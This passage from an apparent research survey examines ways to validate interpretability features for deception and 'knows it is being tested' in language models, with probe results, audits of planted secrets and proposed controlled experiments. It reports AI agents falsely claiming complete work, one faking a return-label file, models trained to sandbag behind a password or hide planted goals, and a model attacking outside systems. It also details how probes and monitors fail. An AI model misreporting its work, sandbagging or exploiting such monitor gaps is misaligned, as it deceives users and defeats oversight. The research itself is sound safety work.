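Here "norm" rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Donnelly and colleagues measured how much probability went to words such as "exam", "benchmark" and "graded". They tried 22 versions of this measure, some of which subtracted the probability of words such as "customer" and "real".

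An Activation Oracle is a copy of a model with extra training to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation from the model they are studying into the copy's first layer and ask a question about it in ordinary language. Here they asked whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed, and compared the scores for the two answers.

All three methods worked best just before the model started its reasoning. These are the AUROC scores at that point for predicting the sign in the "You are an X100" condition. EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain harmful requests with clues that may reveal a test:

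| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from the 16 pairs of statements | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best of the ten probes | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best version of the Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best version of the Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

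No method predicted the sign reliably, and these figures probably overstate the methods' performance because the last three rows show the versions that did best on these same prompts. The researchers also tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. The 95th percentile of the scores for these directions had a median of 0.692 across the four sets, higher than the best probe's 0.661.

The BBH scores are especially misleading. Each BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a method can do well by detecting how the prompt begins. WildChat has a weaker version of the same problem. Its conversations cover many subjects, so a method might only be separating quiz-like questions from other requests. On Triggers, where the prompts are more alike, every method was close to chance.

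The Activation Oracle may also have learned little from its extra training. With that training switched off, the best of 18 ways of asking the question and reading the answer still had a median of 0.580, compared with 0.632 for the full oracle.

### Why the methods may have failed

The sign may be partly responsible for the low scores. If it marks exam-like questions, a probe that correctly detected "someone is evaluating me" would disagree with it and score low. This could explain why the probe built from statements about evaluators failed. It is less convincing for the two probes built from the original model's remarks about test-like questions, because the sign seems to follow such questions, yet these probes had medians of only 0.642 and 0.477.

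Alternatively, the training that added the marker may have moved the information to directions that the original model's probes do not read. The last stages of training also discouraged the model from writing about tests, which may have altered the activations that used to precede such remarks.

Donnelly and colleagues do not test this explanation directly. The closest evidence comes from adding the direction from the 16 pairs of statements to the trained model's activations. Pushing towards evaluation raised the share of marked answers on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing towards deployment lowered it on BBH from 63.2% to 37.9%. The original direction therefore still affects the sign after training, which is evidence against a complete displacement. But it predicted the sign no better than chance on three of the four sets, so it is not a good detector even though it influences the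 sign.

Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that how much the evaluation direction changes depends on the kind of training. They compared the Olmo3 models at successive stages of training. The direction changed considerably when the models first learned to follow instructions, with a similarity between the directions before and after of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. It hardly changed in later stages, where the similarity was at least 0.998. Qwen3.5-27B had already been trained to follow instructions before Donnelly and colleagues began, so its direction may have been fairly stable. However, none of the later Olmo3 stages was designed to stop the model from writing about tests.

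A new probe trained on the finished model's marked and unmarked answers could help distinguish these explanations. If it predicted the sign well on new kinds of prompt, the information would be present in a form the original probes could not detect. If it also failed, the sign might depend on something a linear probe can't detect, or whether the sign appears might be determined only later, while the model is writing its answer.

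## Independent checks that could be built for deception and situational awareness

Researchers can log what a language model did and what information it received, control what it learned in training, and change one detail of its situation at a time. Each approach lets them independently check part of what a label such as "deception" or "knows it is being tested" implies.

| Check | Status | What could mislead both channels | What it can reach |
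|---|---|---|---|
| Records of an agent's actions | Tried, including with probes | The wording of the agent's report | Access to information and false reports, but not intent |
| Planted secrets | Tried in blind audits of whole models | Traces of the training that planted the secret | Behaviour, but belief and intent only if training created them |
| Targeted changes | Tried mainly on behaviour | The words that the change adds | Use, and some evidence of belief and intent |
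| Knowledge fixed by training | Tried on beliefs, but only proposed for deception features | Familiarity with the training documents | Belief, but not intent |

### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent is a model that works through a task using software tools. Ordinary software can log every file the agent opens and every command it runs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used such logs to check agents' reports. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security faults in a billing system, without pressuring them to lie. A file counted as opened if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file.

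In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. It admitted the gap in 152 of these runs, didn't mention it in 213 and explicitly claimed a full review in 409, so about 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. This result requires no judgment about the agent's intent, but it also doesn't establish what the agent believed, because an agent may lose track of one file among many or trust a helper agent that wrongly claims to have read it.

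Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) went further in *AgentDecept* and tested probes against labels based on such records. Their benchmark has 477 tasks that put an agent under pressure, each with a pressure-free version. In one task, the agent has to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

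A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. But at a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected only 7 of the 37. The 1% rate applies to each turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, about 15% of runs without false claims would contain at least one false alarm.

The two channels are not fully independent, even though the labels draw on logs. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled each transcript by comparing it with the log, and the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same finished transcripts. Confident wording in a report could therefore influence both the labels and the probe's results. Because the test runs came from Gemini models, the probe can show only how GLM represents a report it reads and can't show what Gemini represented while writing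 it. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to misleading reports and do not infer intent.

A fixed rule can replace the language-model judge in simple cases. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts an answer as fabricated if it claims a result from a tool but the log contains no tool output. The researchers chose the rule before validating it, but they still lack human labels to compare it with.

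Researchers also can't check many claims using only logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 sessions and found that the agent's report mentioned only 9.4% of its actions on average, so an omission alone can't count as concealment. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". A list of actions can't confirm these, so researchers have to inspect the final files or run the program.

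Even with good logs, the labels depend heavily on the task and on how deception is defined. Zhang and colleagues found no deceptive reports in 472 runs of Claude Opus 5, while Smyth and colleagues found explicit overclaims in 36 of 100 runs of the same model. Both results may be right, but a feature that matched one set of labels could fail to match the other.

To better gauge what the model believes, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first asks it a neutral question about the relevant fact, then counts a false statement as a lie only if the model answered correctly. This rules out simple ignorance, but as with MASK, the model's belief could change during the later conversation.

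### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can also train a secret into a model and ask investigators who don't know the secret to find it. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, the secret was an objective to exploit flaws in how training rewards a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

AuditBench extends this design to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess. An automated investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which sampled many of the model's continuations of different texts.

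SAE features gave little help overall, but on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Features for AI governance and regulation were active, which led the investigator to ask about the subject. Three other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes.

The case supports those features' labels as descriptions of a topic, but the features did not show that the model opposed regulation. Failed audits are also hard to interpret. For a model that wrote fixed answers to programming tests, the SAE revealed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator did not work out the secret. In a more direct check of labels, which has only been proposed so far, investigators would predict which features differ between models with and without a secret, before learning which models have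 one.

The models without a secret would need training similar to that of the models with one, because narrow training can leave readable traces in a model's activations, and a feature might detect those traces instead of the secret. In AuditBench, average success across tools varied with how researchers planted the behaviour, from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest.

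Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether one team could detect another team's sandbagging models, which hide an ability during a test. The first team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and prepared three harmless models as decoys. The second team classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Its most useful method was to train each model on a single correct answer, which restored the hidden abilities but sometimes improved the harmless models too.

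The second team also used deception probes, and these gave mixed results:

- On one sandbagging model, called Cedar, the probes scored clearly higher than on a harmless reference model. A later analysis found that the scores were lower when the prompt contained the password.
- On the other, called Oak, the probes did not score higher when the model was hiding its ability.
- The first team had trained Oak and one harmless model to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options. Both habits set off false alarms.
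- When Cedar played tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception on games it played correctly than on those it deliberately lost.

The password shows that a model has an ability it isn't using. It doesn't reveal a motive, since the model may only have learned to imitate a weaker model when the password is missing.

An easier audit had a better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage their developer's work, but didn't train them to hide it (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A researcher using an automated auditor correctly distinguished them from two harmless models. The auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because the clear evidence was in single transcripts among about 2,100 others. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated auditor found seven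 of ten planted behaviours.

These numbers are too small to estimate error rates. Five correct answers out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy as low as 55%.

### Changing one detail and predicting the result

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one condition. The first is neutral, and the second adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to avoid detection or a conflict between goals. The facts stay the same, and the agent receives them explicitly, for example in a message that a file does not exist. In tasks with software tools, a language-model judge rated GPT-5.6 Sol as deceptive in 2.2% of the neutral cases and 36.8% of the altered ones.

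Xu and colleagues measured only behaviour. To check a feature's label, researchers would also have to predict which features should respond and which should not, as they can when they knock down a gene. This part is a proposal. Suppose an agent has to download a file and report back, and the researchers control whether the download works and whether a manager threatens to replace the agent. If the labels are right, three features should behave as follows:

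| Download | Threat | Agent reports | "Download failed" | "Threat" | "Deception" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes | Success | Off | On | Off |
| Fails | No | Failure | On | Off | Off |
| Fails | Yes | Failure | On | On | Off |
| Fails | Yes | Success | On | On | On |

In the last two rows, the agent gets the same prompt but gives different reports, so a feature that only responds to the prompt can't separate them. The first and last rows have the same report, but it is true in one and false in the other. A feature that separates the rows in both comparisons must respond to more than the threat or the wording of the report.

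The feature may still only mark statements the model knows to be false. To test for intent, the researchers could tell the agent that the manager already has the download log. An agent trying to mislead the manager would then have little reason to make the false claim, but one making it out of habit would probably continue. Smith and colleagues recommend such changes for separating strategy from conditioned responses. Ablating the feature in the last row would then test whether the model uses it when it makes the false claim.

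The added words are the main shared cause of error. A threat's alarming language could directly activate a "deception" feature and also change the report, so researchers should phrase the threat in several ways and include an equally urgent message that gives no reason to lie.

The timing of a change can also affect the result of a check. When Anthropic replayed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems, it added a reminder to leave such systems alone. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. So if a feature doesn't respond to a change, the label may be wrong, or the change may have come too early to affect the model.

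### Knowledge fixed by training

A model's developers can know whether its training data contained a particular fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding a false fact to the training data makes a model believe it. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 40,000 invented documents for each of 24 false facts, then looked for three signs of belief: using the fact in related tasks, defending it when challenged, and representing it internally the way the model represents true statements.

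Plausible false facts often passed these tests of belief. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Probes could also distinguish these less plausible facts from genuine knowledge. Training records therefore show what a model has read, but researchers still have to test whether the model believes it.

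A fact's absence from the training data also doesn't prove that the model has no belief about it. Before the extra training, Llama often favoured the false versions of recent events that weren't in its training data, because those versions were more plausible than what had happened.

Researchers could produce lies and honest statements with identical wording by teaching copies of a model different facts. For example, one copy could learn that an invented shop closes at five, and another that it closes at six. Researchers would then give both copies the same reason to tell a customer "six". A feature for known falsehoods should be active only in the first copy. This proposed check would test belief but not intent.

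The training documents could distort the results from both channels. If the first copy has read "five" thousands of times, "six" may just be an unexpected word, and a feature that tracks surprise would pass the test. As a control, a third copy could read the same number of documents that mention closing at five but explain that this is a mistake and the shop closes at six. For this copy, "six" would be a true statement despite the mentions of "five".

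### A full test for a "knows it is being tested" feature

Controlling what a model knows could also provide confirmed cases for evaluation awareness. The marker that Donnelly and colleagues trained into a model appeared mostly in response to exam-like questions. The following design, also a proposal, would keep a prompt's wording from determining the result.

1. **Fix the feature.** Researchers choose the feature, the layer and the threshold using other data, and don't change them later.
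2. **Train two copies of the model.** Invented documents describe a company whose requests carry a code. The first copy learns that codes beginning with K mark tests and codes beginning with M mark customers' requests. The second copy learns the reverse.
3. **Teach a consequence separately.** Other documents explain that the company files work from tests in one folder and work for customers in another. No document connects a code with a folder.
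4. **Give both copies the same requests.** Each request is a different ordinary task and ends with an instruction to file the result. It doesn't mention testing.
5. **Confirm each case.** A request is a positive case if the copy's training makes it a test and the copy files it as one. It is a negative case if both point to a customer.
6. **Compare the feature with the predictions.** The feature should be active for K in the first copy and for M in the second.

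A feature that responds only to the text of the request would react the same way in both copies, so it would be wrong in one of them. The copy has to combine two facts it learned separately to choose the right folder, so a correct choice is some evidence that it recognized the test. Ablating the feature and checking whether the choice of folder changes would test whether the model uses the feature.

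A copy might still learn that K means "special handling" rather than testing, and both the folder and the feature could then reflect that meaning. A third code, for urgent requests, would be a control because it should not activate a feature for testing. Researchers should also teach the copy a second sign of testing, such as the sender's department, and use that sign only in the final test.

The number of cases follows from a short calculation. If the feature's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent negative cases is

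(1 − p)ⁿ

A feature with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms in 300 confirmed negatives with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If researchers see no false alarms in 300 confirmed negatives, they can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the feature's false-alarm rate is below 1%. A feature that detects only 90% of positive cases would detect 29 out of 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. If the feature detects all 29 confirmed positives, researchers can therefore conclude with the same confidence that its sensitivity is at least 90%. Each conclusion has a 5% risk of error, so the confidence that both are true is at least 90%.

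Good features can easily fail this test. One with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 99% would make no errors on either sample only about 55% of the time. Allowing one error in each sample requires 473 negatives and 46 positives to support the same conclusions. Researchers must choose these numbers in advance, because adding cases after a failure would weaken the guarantee.

Even a perfect feature would fail if just one of the 300 "negatives" were really positive.

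Repeated answers to the same request are not independent cases. Anthropic notes that repeated samples from the same point in a run are so strongly correlated that taking more of them adds little precision. If the 300 negatives were ten answers to each of 30 requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same request, they would provide only as much information as about 55 independent cases. Finding no false alarms among them would then show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%.

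### Cases outside the sample

The calculation holds only if future cases come from the same population as the sample. Suppose the feature raises false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary requests but 10% of requests about computer security. If security requests make up 1% of the sample, the overall false alarm rate is 0.3%, and the feature has about a 40% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 negatives. For a customer with 30% security requests, the rate would be about 3%, three times the calculated limit.

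Taylor and colleagues had a similar problem with their deception probes. One harmless model scored suspiciously high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set.

Confirming the cases also narrows the sample. The researchers exclude unclear cases, such as a copy filing a request in the wrong folder, and the feature may fail most often on these. The results apply only to these two copies, since further training could change what the feature responds to.

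The confirmed positives would leave out the most worrying cases, in which a model hides that it recognizes a test. The two copies have no reason to hide this, so they file the work openly. A model that wanted to hide it could choose the customer folder, and the researchers would never count that case as a confirmed positive. Even if the feature scored perfectly on 29 positives, the researchers would learn little about whether it works on a model that is hiding what it knows.
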